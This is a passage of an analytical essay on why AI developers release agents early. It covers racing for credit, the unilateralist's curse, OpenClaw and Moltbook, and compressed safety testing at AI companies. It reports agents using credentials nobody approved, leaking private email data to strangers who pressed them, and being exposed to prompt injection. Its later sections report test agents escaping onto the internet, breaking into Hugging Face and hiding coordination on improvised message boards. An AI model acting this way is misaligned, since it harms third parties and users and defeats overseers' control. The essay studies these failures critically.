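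They then compared projects at the 90th percentile of potential with projects at the 10th, using 16,215 structures from ordinary university and company laboratories. The high-potential projects were over 60% more likely to end up in a race between teams, although only about one in ten did. Scientists finished them about two and a half months sooner, when a typical project took 1.8 years, and the resulting structures were 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

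Difficulty does not seem to explain the whole quality gap, even if important proteins are harder to work out. Controlling for the size of the protein shrinks the gap by only a tenth, and the same lead scientists did worse work on their more promising projects. The most informative comparison is with structural genomics groups, which governments fund to map as many proteins as possible. They write a journal paper for only 19% of their structures, against 83% for other laboratories, so they have less to gain from being first. If difficulty explained the whole gap, the quality of their work would fall as steeply with a protein's potential as it does in other laboratories. It falls much less, and Hill and Stein attribute the difference, about 0.4 standard deviations, to competition. They also ran a survey experiment across several sciences, in which researchers who believed a project was very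 competitive said they would work faster and do fewer quality checks.

The structural genomics groups also deposited structures about a year sooner, on average, than other laboratories, largely because they seldom stopped to write a paper. So weakening the reward for being first does not have to make everyone wait longer.

It is debatable how far this carries over to AI. Later teams recovered most of the lost quality by solving the same proteins again, at about $120,000 each. Hill and Stein put the total cost at between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since the archive opened in 1971. The damage was mostly to research budgets, whereas an agent released with a hidden fault can harm people for as long as it stays in use, and releasing a better version the next year does not undo that harm. Still, the study gives good reason to think that wanting to be first can lower quality, even among careful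 professionals who have little direct profit to make.

### Excitement

People also build things because they want to see them work. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that made the first atomic bombs, gave the best-known statement of this motive when he testified in April 1954: "When you see something that is technically sweet, you go ahead and do it." He added that people argue about what to do with it only after the technical success. WIST (2025), a collection of quotations, traces the remark to the transcript of his security hearing before a board of the US Atomic Energy Commission.

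Oppenheimer was defending himself at the time. Physics Today's *Planning reactions to the Oppenheimer security clearance review* explains that the Atomic Energy Commission had suspended his clearance over 24 allegations, and that his emphatic opposition to the hydrogen bomb had made him enemies in government. At the hearing he had to explain, among other things, why he had advised against the bomb in 1949 and had stopped arguing by 1951. He answered that the design had improved. He said he could not imagine that his committee's report would have had the same tone if its members had known in late 1949 what they had learned by early 1951.

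Oppenheimer opposed the bomb for as long as the design looked poor, so his remark does not show that scientists cannot help themselves, as people sometimes suggest when they quote it. If his account is right, objections weaken when a project starts to work, which for a weapon, and perhaps for some AI systems, is also when the danger becomes real. His account deserves only limited weight, because he had been accused of disloyalty and had good reason to present his change of mind as something any physicist would have done.

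He was also talking about making the bomb, and left its use for later discussion. Excitement of this sort better explains why a company builds an agent and tries it out than why the company releases it to the public.

### The race for a million-dollar theorem

In September 2026, rumours led two groups to race to answer some of the most famous questions in mathematics. The Navier–Stokes problem is whether the equations for fluid flow can break down, so that a flow that starts smoothly reaches unlimited speed in a finite time. It is one of seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million reward.

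OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives the company's side. OpenAI had been training a new internal model since 28 August. On 1 September its researchers heard that somebody had solved two of the Millennium problems, and within about a day they had agents running on the unfinished model to work on all the open problems. After the agents solved an easier, related problem, the researchers moved more of them to Navier–Stokes, where the successful group grew to about 10,000. These agents proved on 5 September, 88 hours after the start, that the breakdown can happen. Turning the proof into a form that software could check took another 17 hours. *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (Mills, 2026) reports that OpenAI executives put the cost in the millions of dollars. The company does not intend to claim the prize.

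The rumour was wrong. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains that Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, a researcher at Anthropic, had solved a related problem about fluids without friction. They had a computer-checked proof by 22 August and meant to spend more time on an elegant write-up. When they learned that OpenAI had heard about their progress, they published on the night of 7 September, 12 hours before the company. Buckmaster apologised for one of their three papers, which he said "can only be described as AI slop". An important result came out in worse shape because the researchers feared that somebody else would publish first. Hill and Stein found the same pattern across thousands of proteins.

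A priority dispute followed. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had got its direction from his and Alpöge's work, some of which they had done with OpenAI's tools. OpenAI replied that its researchers and agents had not seen that work before it was public, but that it could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. Buckmaster also alleged that Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI had wanted Alpöge's name off a joint paper because he worked for a competitor. Bubeck called the allegations false, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Claims 'Internal AI Model' Just Cracked A $1 Million Math Mystery*.

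OpenAI published a proof but did not release the model. If it did anything too early, it was deploying the model internally. Thousands of agents ran on the model while it was still in training, and the company replaced it with a newer version partway through. This was less than two months after the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI says it used the same monitoring and isolation as in all tests of its most advanced models. The episode is good evidence of how fast a rumour can prompt a company to act, but it does not show that the company dropped any safeguard to do so.

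### Telling the motives apart

After rumours that Anthropic's models had solved a major problem, Altman explained OpenAI's effort by writing, "We were curious if ours could do it too." That could describe excitement, rivalry or both. Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis* reports that OpenAI's researchers were euphoric and called one another with the news. It also reports that people inside the company saw the proof as a victory in a commercial race, with both companies preparing to sell shares to the public.

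Two thought experiments help to separate these motives. One removes the profit, and the other removes the audience.

| Motive | If there were no profit to make | If nobody were watching |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of falling behind | Remains if the developer could still lose something else, such as influence | Remains, because it depends on what the developer believes about its rivals |
| Credit | Remains | Disappears |
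| Excitement | Remains | Remains, but a private success satisfies it |

The protein laboratories come fairly close to a race without a profit motive. University scientists raced although they had no product to sell, but credit leads to grants and promotions, so money was never entirely absent. The structural genomics groups give some idea of what happens when scientists care less about recognition. Both comparisons suggest that credit has an effect of its own.

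The motives in the mathematics race are harder to separate. Excitement alone could have led OpenAI to try its new model on a famous problem, and the company says that the jump in the model's performance inspired it as much as the rumours did. But the researchers started when they heard about a rival, which looks more like fear of falling behind. The timing is weak evidence, though, because the model was only four days into its training by then. The proof arrived on 5 September, which would have satisfied curiosity, so the announcement three days later needs another explanation. Credit is an obvious one, though OpenAI says it wanted to inform the world about the pace of progress. It also offered Buckmaster and Alpöge a joint announcement that would recognise their priority. The offer counts somewhat against credit as the main motive, but OpenAI believed at the time that they had solved Navier–Stokes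 too, and a joint announcement would have been better for it than coming second.

Profit can't be separated from the other motives in this case. According to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, OpenAI and Anthropic had both been using difficult mathematics as a form of marketing, so admiration from mathematicians also helped them appeal to customers and investors. The other motives are easier to see in developers who give agents away, such as Peter Steinberger with OpenClaw.

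The distinction matters for anyone who wants to slow releases. Making a company pay for the harm it causes reduces its expected profit, but does little to deter a researcher who wants to be first and won't be paying the damages. Sharing credit between teams that finish close together might do more, since a team would then lose less by checking for another month. Fear of a rival depends on beliefs that can be false, and with accurate information, OpenAI would have known that Buckmaster and Alpöge had no Navier–Stokes proof to match. But better information does not always help, because in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, teams that know how capable they are take more risks. Excitement is probably the hardest motive to regulate through rules on public release, because researchers can satisfy it by running the system in private.

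### Reputation can also punish a release

A developer that cares about its standing should also fear releasing something bad. OpenAI lost goodwill over its proof among the people best able to appreciate it. More than two dozen winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed an open letter, "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics", warning that the industry's rush to solve problems could undermine the purpose of the subject. Terence Tao, a Fields medallist, worried that mathematicians would stop sharing unfinished work if AI companies treated open problems as targets, as the Free Press Journal reports.

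The criticism had some effect. OpenAI helped set up an independent group of leading mathematicians to advise it, even though mathematicians have very little power over its revenue. It is less clear that the company slowed down. Its model kept producing proofs in private during the argument, and OpenAI later published more than 700 papers at once, with advances related to three of the five remaining Millennium Prize Problems. A researcher at Anthropic called that release "obviously the most significant moment in mathematical history", the Hindustan Times reports. A company may well accept criticism of how it releases results if the results themselves bring that much praise.

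Reputation also restrains developers better when outsiders can judge a release quickly. Mathematicians could read OpenAI's proof and Buckmaster's complaint within hours of each other. A fault in an agent may take months to find, and by then its developer has already received credit for being first. Even faults that anyone can look up do not always deter people. The Protein Data Bank publishes quality scores for every structure alongside the names of the scientists who made it, but scientists still rushed the important structures.

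## Why can one developer decide for everyone?

Damages and bad publicity hold back some developers, but a public release needs only one developer to go ahead. If ten groups can build the same agent and nine judge it too dangerous to release, the tenth can still release it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this the unilateralist's curse. When any one of several actors can take a step alone, the most optimistic actor decides for everyone, so the step is taken too often.

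One of their examples is the introduction of wild rabbits to Australia. Many people could have introduced them in the mid-nineteenth century. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, imported a dozen or two, reportedly saying that a few rabbits "could do little harm". Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. Austin need not have been malicious or unusually foolish to do this, only more optimistic about the effects of rabbits than the other people who could have imported them.

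The curse differs from the race to the bottom, in which developers release early because each gains by getting ahead of the others. In the model of Bostrom and colleagues, every developer wants what is best for everyone, and they disagree only about whether releasing the system would do harm.

### How the most hopeful estimate wins

Suppose that releasing a certain agent is worth −1 to society, on a scale where anything below zero does more harm than good. Nobody knows this figure. Each developer makes its own estimate, which equals the true value plus a random error, and releases if the estimate is above zero. The errors follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so developers are as likely to be too gloomy as too hopeful. A developer releases only if its error is greater than 1, and the chance of that is

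p = 1 − Φ(1) ≈ 0.16

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If N developers make independent errors, the chance that at least one of them releases is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

With five developers this comes to about 58%, and with ten to about 82%. The same formula gives the chances for other true values.

| True value of release | 1 developer | 2 developers | 5 developers | 10 developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
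| −2 | 2% | 4% | 11% | 21% |
| −1 | 16% | 29% | 58% | 82% |
| −0.5 | 31% | 52% | 84% | 98% |
| +1 | 84% | 97% | over 99% | over 99% |

Adding developers doesn't make any of them a worse judge, and the average estimate stays at −1. But the highest of five estimates is, on average, slightly above zero. This effect helps when a release is good, because a few overcautious developers cannot stop the others. The curse is worst for mildly or moderately harmful releases, since a disastrous one will look bad to nearly everyone.

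Restraint by a single developer has a limited effect. If one of the five gets a favourable estimate and holds back anyway, there is still a 50% chance that one of the other four releases. The risk may also grow over time, because developers who reconsider after every new version get another chance to be too hopeful. Five developers who make two independent judgments each are as likely to release as ten who make one.

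### Sharing, adjusting and voting

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity," under which anyone in this position who is acting for the common good should become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the unilateralist's curse. They describe several ways to do this.

The most direct remedy is for developers to share their data and reasoning before anyone decides. If they can't, each can correct its own estimate. A sensible bidder at an auction offers less than the item seems to be worth, because the winner is usually whoever overestimated it most. Similarly, a developer can consider what its estimate would mean if it were the highest in the group. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that, if a release is equally likely beforehand to be good or bad, two developers should each release only if their estimate of its value is above 0.54, and four only if it is above 1. With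 four developers and a release worth −1, the threshold of 1 cuts the chance of release from 50% to 9%.

Developers can also keep their own opinions but let the group decide what to do. They might follow an existing law or custom, hold a vote, or hand the decision to one person. Bostrom and colleagues point out that even a rule letting the tallest person decide would remove the bias, though they do not expect anyone to adopt it. The table compares these rules for five developers with independent errors.

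| Rule | Release worth −1 goes ahead | Release worth +1 goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Each developer decides alone | 58% | over 99% |
| Each releases only if its estimate is above 1 | 11% | 97% |
| One developer, chosen in advance, decides for all | 16% | 84% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 97% |
| All share their estimates and act on the average | 1% | 99% |

On these figures, a vote prevents nearly all the harm and has very little downside. But someone has to decide who votes, and the losing side has to accept the result. A vote among only those able to release the system excludes everyone else who will live with the consequences. It also excludes people who never learned to build the system because they thought it too dangerous, which tilts the vote towards release. American biologists managed something similar in 1974, when they paused research on recombinant DNA until they could agree on safety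 rules. They knew who was doing the work, but nobody has a list of the people who could publish an AI agent.

### When the curse is weaker, or a blessing

Developers read the same research and run many of the same tests, so their errors are probably correlated. If the errors of five developers have a correlation of 0.2, the chance that at least one of them releases a system worth −1 is 51%, compared with 58% if their errors are independent. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical range for human forecasters. It also reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three AI models on 568 forecasting questions. If the developers' errors were that strongly correlated, the chance of release would be 32%, still twice the chance with a single developer.

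Correlated errors also make the remedies less effective. With a correlation of 0.77, five developers who pool their estimates still release 13% of the time, compared with 1% if their errors are independent. Forecasting questions differ from release decisions, but developers who come to rely on similar AI models to judge risks could make similarly correlated errors. They would disagree less, and comparing their estimates would catch fewer of their mistakes.

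Another objection is that acting alone has often done good. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, lists people such as Harriet Tubman and Oskar Schindler, and argues that conformity, punishment and the difficulty of finding better ways to do things already discourage independent action enough. Bostrom and colleagues concede much of this history, and discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War when most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't.

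Letting dissenters act alone can lead to better decisions when the whole field is biased against new things. Suppose a release is worth +1, but everyone estimates it one point too low on average. A majority of five then approves it only half the time, but if each can act alone, somebody releases it 97% of the time. The curse helps in this case because it offsets the field's bias.

*The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier version of the paper, considers whether lone action may have worked in the past because it offset excessive deference to authority, as in this example, or because of luck. People should stop relying on it if it worked by luck, and if it worked by offsetting deference, they should first ask whether that deference still exists. In science it has probably weakened, since scientists now win honours for being first. It is also hard to find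 much deference among AI developers, so the historical record seems a poor argument for releasing agents without consulting anyone.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the theory but thinks that institutions usually contain the problem. A researcher with a promising malaria drug need not worry much about possible side effects, because the drug will go through years of trials before patients receive it. He expects the curse to matter most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and he puts future AI in all three groups. He worries more about large technology companies than small ones, because a large company can reach many people at once, while regulators can more easily deal with a small company's product afterwards. This distinction was reasonable for products that depend on their maker, but it fits free software badly, because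 one person can now reach as many users as a large company and cannot withdraw the code.

The model also assumes that a release has the same value whoever makes it, but developers often believe otherwise. According to *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a developer that thinks its rivals are more careless than it is becomes more eager to go first as the feared catastrophe gets larger. So pessimists, as well as optimists, can release early. Bostrom and colleagues describe how the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised in 1939 that uranium might make a bomb possible and at first resolved to tell nobody. When war broke out, fear of a German bomb persuaded him to confide in colleagues, which set off the British project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat.

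### OpenClaw

People have been publishing AI agents on their own initiative since at least 2023. In March of that year Toran Bruce Richards released Auto-GPT, free software that let OpenAI's GPT-4 break a goal into steps and work through them. Within weeks an anonymous user had set up a version called ChaosGPT and told it to destroy humanity. It looked up nuclear weapons, posted threats on Twitter and got no further. The models of the time were too unreliable for either program to do much. But ChaosGPT showed that once Richards had published the software, anyone could decide what to use it for.

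OpenClaw came when the models were much better. Its creator, the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger, had sold a software company he spent 13 years building. He says in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for OpenClaw* that he had wanted a personal AI assistant since April 2025 but assumed the big AI companies would make one. By November they hadn't. "I was annoyed that it didn't exist," he says, "so I just prompted it into existence." The first version, which took about an hour to make, passed WhatsApp messages from his phone to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and sent back the replies. He published the code late that month.

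On a trip to Marrakesh, Steinberger absent-mindedly sent the agent a voice message, which he had never equipped it to handle, and it replied anyway. The agent had identified the audio format, converted the file, found a key to OpenAI's services on his computer and used it to get the recording transcribed. Steinberger was delighted, but the agent had used a credential for a purpose that nobody had approved. The flexibility that made the product useful also made its behaviour hard to predict.

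Around New Year he put his agent into a public chat room on Discord. "I hadn't built sandboxing in yet," he says, meaning the isolation that limits what an agent can reach on a computer. The agent's only protection was an instruction to obey only him. Strangers tried to hack it while he kept working in front of them, and he thinks watching this made people understand the idea.

In late January a post on the technology site Hacker News brought the project a much larger audience. It had 2 million visitors within days, and according to *Agents Unleashed*, Mac Mini computers sold out as hobbyists bought separate machines for their agents. Less than three months after the first code appeared, Willison (2026) counted 600 contributors and 196,000 stars, which users of the code-sharing site GitHub give to projects they like. The project changed its name twice in one week, from Clawdbot to Moltbot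 after a trademark complaint from Anthropic, and then to OpenClaw.

Security researchers soon examined OpenClaw. Jamieson O'Reilly found hundreds of its control servers exposed to the internet, Krebs on Security (2026) reports. Someone who got into one could hide messages from the owner or change the agent's replies before the owner saw them. O'Reilly also showed how easily an attacker could spread harmful code through ClawHub, a public store of add-ons called skills. The agents were also at risk of prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions hidden in a web page or message as though its owner had written them. *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg* (Mijares Torres, 2026) mentions a user whose agent sent hundreds of unwanted messages after he gave it access to iMessage.

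Steinberger did not claim that the software was safe. In a statement to CNBC, quoted in TechTarget's *OpenClaw and Moltbook explained*, he called it a "free, open source hobby project" that needed careful configuration. "It's not meant for non-technical users," he wrote, adding that he and his collaborators were working to make it suitable for them. He also said that researchers around the world were helping to improve its security, according to SlashGear's *The Hottest New AI Agent Is Here*. Non-technical users installed it anyway, and he responded that "the cat's out of the bag", according to *OpenClaw Creator Makes Strong Case Against OpenClaw* on flyingpenguin, a blog hostile to the project. His response was dismissive, but he was right that he could no longer stop them.

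### Moltbook

In late January another entrepreneur, Matt Schlicht, launched Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post and humans can only watch. Shapira and colleagues report that it registered 2.6 million agents in its first weeks. Some posts discussed religion or an AI uprising, and screenshots of them alarmed many people.

The posts are weak evidence about what agents do when left alone. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, looked into some of the most popular ones and found that they came from bots whose owners were promoting their own apps. According to TechTarget, he thought the rest was probably a mix of human writing, AI writing, and AI writing on topics humans had chosen. However, researchers at the security company Wiz did find real security faults in the site, whose misconfigured databases exposed private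 data.

Moltbook also led to a dating site on which agents could act for their owners. Jack Luo, a computer science student, discovered that his OpenClaw agent had created a profile for him there and was screening possible partners, though he had not explicitly asked it to. Another profile used photographs of a Malaysian model without her consent. Steinberger built neither site, and the model had not chosen to use any of this software. But he had made it possible for Schlicht and others to make further decisions for everyone when he published OpenClaw.

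### From hobby to industry

On 14 February 2026 Steinberger announced that he was joining OpenAI and that OpenClaw would move to an independent foundation. He wrote that his goal when he started exploring AI was "to have fun and inspire people". He could have built a large company around OpenClaw, but he had already spent 13 years on a company and the idea did not excite him. He wanted to make an agent that "even my mum can use", which he said would need much more thought about safety. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, expected the work to become central to the company's products, according to Help Net Security's *OpenClaw creator Peter Steinberger joins OpenAI*.

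Other organisations had to respond to OpenClaw whether they liked it or not. In March the Chinese government moved to restrict its use in state agencies and banks, while several Chinese local governments announced support for businesses built on it. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, compared OpenClaw to a virus in February, but by May the company was testing a product based on it.

Steinberger became more precise about security. In a talk given about five months after the launch and summarised in AI Engineer's *State of the Claw*, he recommended restricting who can give an agent instructions, isolating agents that several people share and keeping passwords out of agents' reach. The software has changed less than this advice might suggest. OpenClaw 2.0, released on 30 August, is faster to install and easier to use, but users still have to switch on its sandbox, and the software stores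 passwords and other secrets without encryption. By November the foundation was trying to attract large companies as users, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw at one* (2026).

OpenClaw fits part of the theory well, because many people could have built it and one person did. *Why trying to secure OpenClaw is ridiculous*, by the security company Aikido, assumes that Anthropic could have made the same thing earlier and chose not to. That is a guess, although a large company would have had more to lose than a single developer if its agent leaked customers' email.

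The theory fits Steinberger's motives less well. Bostrom and colleagues imagine developers who each estimate what a release is worth to society. Steinberger describes wanting a tool, enjoying himself and showing other people the result. Asked why he had succeeded where so many companies had not, he replied, "It's hard to compete against someone who's just there to have fun." When anyone can release, the first to do so may be the person who worries least about the risks rather than the one who has misjudged them most. If that person never estimated the release's value to society, sharing estimates would do little to stop them.

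### What twenty researchers found in two weeks

Some of the best evidence on how OpenClaw agents behaved comes from a study Shapira and colleagues did as the software was becoming famous. They ran six agents, four on the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own isolated virtual computer and could rewrite its own instructions. Over two weeks, the researchers found at least ten significant security breaches.

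The agent that disabled its own email program did so for a researcher who was not its owner. She had told it a made-up password, asked it to keep the password secret and then pressed it to delete the email containing it. The agent had no tool for deleting single emails, so with her approval it wiped its whole email setup. The owner could not use the account until he set it up again, but the email was still on the provider's server.

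Another agent managed a mailbox in which the researchers had planted a social security number, bank details and medical information. It refused when someone other than the owner asked directly for the social security number, but sent the full email unredacted when the same person asked for that. The agent that wiped its email setup also gave another outsider the senders and subjects of 124 emails after he claimed to be in a hurry, and then the full text of nine that had nothing to do with him.

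These agents would probably have caused less trouble if a careful owner had given them fewer powers. They were also less independent than they sound, since scheduled tasks often failed to run and people started most of what the agents did. But causing the failures took no technical skill. In all three cases a stranger got what they wanted mainly by asking in the right way, though some other attempts failed, including one to get an agent to fake an email's sender.

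### Reckless release or open test?

The case against Steinberger rests largely on facts he volunteered. He connected an agent to a public chat room before he had built any isolation for it. He also said the software was not for non-technical users while it was becoming easier for them to install. He told Fridman that for a long time people had to download the code and build it themselves, which kept most casual users away. A one-line installation command later removed that obstacle. *Who is OpenClaw for?*, a developer's blog post, argues that people who can follow the installation steps often cannot judge what they have given the agent access to.

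The case for him is that the faults came to light early and among enthusiasts. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a security researcher at Georgetown University, said in *OpenClaw is the bad boy of AI agents* (Goldman, 2026) that it was good that hobbyists were trying such agents first, because everyone would learn a lot from their experience before large companies adopted the technology. This is a version of the argument that developers learn about safety by releasing. The code was open, so researchers could inspect it without asking permission, and many of the early users sensibly ran their agents on separate computers.

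A smaller test could have revealed some of the same problems as the public release. Shea-Blymyer himself described the main security concerns as classic ones, such as giving a program more permission than its owner realises. Shapira and colleagues found their ten breaches with twenty people and six isolated machines, so gated access would have been enough. But they might never have run the study if OpenClaw had not already been popular. A small test also could not have shown how many owners would leave their servers open to the internet.

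An open test is more useful if somebody acts on the results. By February the dangers of running OpenClaw without isolation were well known, but six months later version 2.0 still left the sandbox off unless the user turned it on. Publishing the code for other programmers to experiment with seems defensible, since they could understand the warnings and mostly put their own data at risk. Making it easy for everyone else to install before the safe settings were the default is much harder to defend. The developers had no need to rush that step, because the project already had more attention than they could handle.

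## How does pressure to release override caution inside a company?

Peter Steinberger had no colleagues whose job was to object before he published OpenClaw. Large AI companies employ people to test models, advise on risks and write safety reports. Accounts from inside these companies describe how a release can go ahead on schedule despite those employees' doubts, or before they have had time to evaluate it. Most of these accounts concern OpenAI, but that is only weak evidence that OpenAI is more careless than its rivals. Journalists follow it closely, and there would be no such accounts of a company whose staff never talked to journalists.

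### Setting the launch date first

In spring 2024 OpenAI's leaders set a May launch date for GPT-4o, a model that would power ChatGPT, and invited employees to a launch party before safety testing had begun. According to a Washington Post story that the Sun Journal carried, testers compressed their work into one week, despite complaints from employees. It was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its new procedure for catching catastrophic risks, and "we basically failed at the process," said one person familiar with the matter.

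A member of the testing team, speaking anonymously, said that a week was enough to complete the tests, though he accepted that the timing had been "squeezed". The team had rehearsed for weeks and lined up human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars, so that it could start testing as soon as it had the model.

A fixed release date cuts into testing most because testing comes last. Suppose a company allows six weeks to finish a model and four to test it. If the model is three weeks late and the launch date does not move, the testers have one week left. A fixed date also changes what the testers have to prove. Without one, they can ask for more time because they are unsure, but once the company has told its staff and customers when to expect the product, the testers need a result bad enough to justify cancelling the launch.

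OpenAI sensibly planned for part of this problem. In April, its leaders agreed that if the tests turned up anything alarming, the company would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. A bad result would then have lowered the quality of the release without delaying it, which made bad results easier to report. But the plan did not provide more time, and the team had to warn the Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the results and advises leaders, that it would have little time to analyse them.

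Many employees had expected GPT-4o to pass, and nothing in the story suggests that it should have failed. But rushing the test weakened the testing procedure. A company that rushes a test it expects a model to pass learns little about what it would do if a model failed.

### Cutting the time for tests

OpenAI promised to allow more time in future, and the tester said the team had told itself, "Let's not do it again." Less than a year later, the Financial Times reported that short tests had become usual. City AM's summary of the report, *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, says testers had days to examine new models, sometimes less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4. Eight people, either OpenAI staff or outside testers, described the change, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025).

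OpenAI replied that it used automated tools and tested models in nearly final form. The point about automation is fair. If software can put thousands of questions to a model overnight, days of testing may cover more than months once did, so the number of days is a poor measure of care. It is more useful to know which dangers the testers looked for, how hard they tried to bring them out, and whether they tested the version that customers received.

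Those points in the report are more worrying than the number of days. Some researchers inside OpenAI said that the company no longer tested rigorously for risks such as help with making biological weapons. Testing a nearly final model also leaves the last changes unchecked. Goldman and Kahn (2025) report in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, also objected that the company's revised framework no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, meaning models that developers have adjusted with further training. Adler said he was still glad to see the framework updated.

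Automated testing probably saves less time with agents than with chatbots. Some of an agent's faults may appear only after days of contact with other people, as in the two-week study by Shapira and colleagues, and faster software does not shorten that period.

### Publishing the safety report late or never

AI companies usually publish a safety report with a major model, often called a system card, that describes the tests they ran and what they found. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without one. In a TechCrunch story excerpted by AllSides (2025), a company spokesperson explained that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model". OpenAI also said that the model beat some of its existing models on certain tests, particularly in programming, one of the main uses of agents.

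Goldman and Kahn note that other companies had released models with no safety report, or published one months later. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told them that companies were using technical definitions of "frontier" as an excuse. The company that wants to release a model also decides whether it counts as frontier, so it can easily exempt itself from reporting when a report would cause delay.

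A company that hasn't published a test report may still have run the tests. But the product works just as well without the report, so busy staff can easily put it off. The delay matters because writing up the results before launch makes staff notice which tests are incomplete. A report that appears months later may still be useful to users, but it comes too late to affect the decision to release.

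By 2026, outsiders were making similar complaints about incident reporting. Outside researchers found that, starting in May, a group of agents, apparently OpenAI's, had escaped onto the internet and turned a German website into a message board for themselves. The researchers wrote that OpenAI seemed to have known and never disclosed it, according to an NPR story carried by WYSO, *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026). OpenAI did not respond to NPR's questions about the episode. Companies have few duties under American law to disclose such incidents, and California's reporting law sets a high threshold.

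### Getting used to warnings

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan described how organisations come to accept danger. She studied the space shuttle that broke apart soon after take-off in January 1986, killing all seven people on board, after a rubber seal in a booster rocket failed to hold back hot gas. Engineers had found damaged seals after earlier flights, although the design allowed for no damage. Each time, they analysed the damage, judged the risk acceptable and carried on, and they then compared later damage with what they had already accepted. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. The people involved did not think they were breaking rules. Their standard shifted a little at a time, and every safe landing seemed to confirm their judgement.

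The space shuttle landed safely 24 times before the Challenger disaster, but those landings were weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. Even if every flight had carried a 4% chance of disaster, the shuttle would have had a 38% chance of completing all 24 safely. A company that has released a dozen AI models without a catastrophe has a shorter record, and its next model is likely to be more capable than any of those.

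OpenAI's shorter testing periods may be an example of release pressure overriding caution. A one-week test was an embarrassment in 2024, but by spring 2025 testers were describing tests that short as normal. Better tools could also have made shorter tests reasonable, and only the company's own records could show which explanation is correct.

The best-documented case of staff continuing despite a warning comes from internal testing, before any release, and involves the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI had known since late May that models under test were exploiting a flaw to reach the internet, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised another alert, which staff traced to agents using an improvised message board to move around the company's network. The on-call staff decided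 the evaluation did not need to stop. The agents later ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI concluded that, with hindsight, some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

If the staff let the test run because earlier escapes had done no visible harm, they were doing what Vaughan described. They may also have misunderstood the alert or been too busy to look into it. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *They said they would build AI safely. Then it went rogue* (2026) reports that after staff had found one breakout and cleaned up the affected system, the agents broke out again two days later, and nobody at OpenAI realised until Hugging Face disclosed that it had been hacked. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who had backed Altman's removal in 2023, blamed speed for the failures at both OpenAI and Anthropic, saying the companies were "not taking the time to do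 things well".

The Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic's researchers at first took the Hugging Face break-in as proof that their own approach was safer. Then the company disclosed that its test agents had attacked outside companies as well. In three cases a contractor, Irregular, had mistakenly left the models connected to the internet, and Meta reported a break-in with the same cause. Irregular said it had fixed the problem. Anthropic had been confident partly because it had not heard of any failures. This differs slightly from the error Vaughan described, in which the shuttle engineers knew about the damage but misjudged it.

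OpenAI has since changed how it responds to alarms. It says in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its most serious alerts now go to the safety, security and research teams at once. These teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Anyone who wants to continue must therefore justify it, whereas in June the test simply continued. The rule covers training and testing, so it does not prevent a hurried launch. A similar rule for releases would remove much of the pressure that a fixed date puts on testers.

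### When people who object leave

Employees who object to a release and are overruled may leave, and if many do, the next objection is less likely to come from inside the company. Jan Leike, who co-led an OpenAI team working on the dangers of far more advanced AI, resigned days after the GPT-4o launch. He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". More people left in autumn 2026, and their complaints varied.

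Jacob Coxon announced on 8 September that he was leaving Anthropic, after three years of research there and at OpenAI. He wrote that the two companies cared more about beating each other than about safety and were "gambling with our lives". Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Anthropic had recently said it was acting to put safety ahead of speed when the two conflict. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, agreed with Coxon that AI could kill everyone but said he believed the company was "trying its best". Coxon's main concern was how quickly the companies were developing new systems, so his resignation is only indirect evidence about releases.

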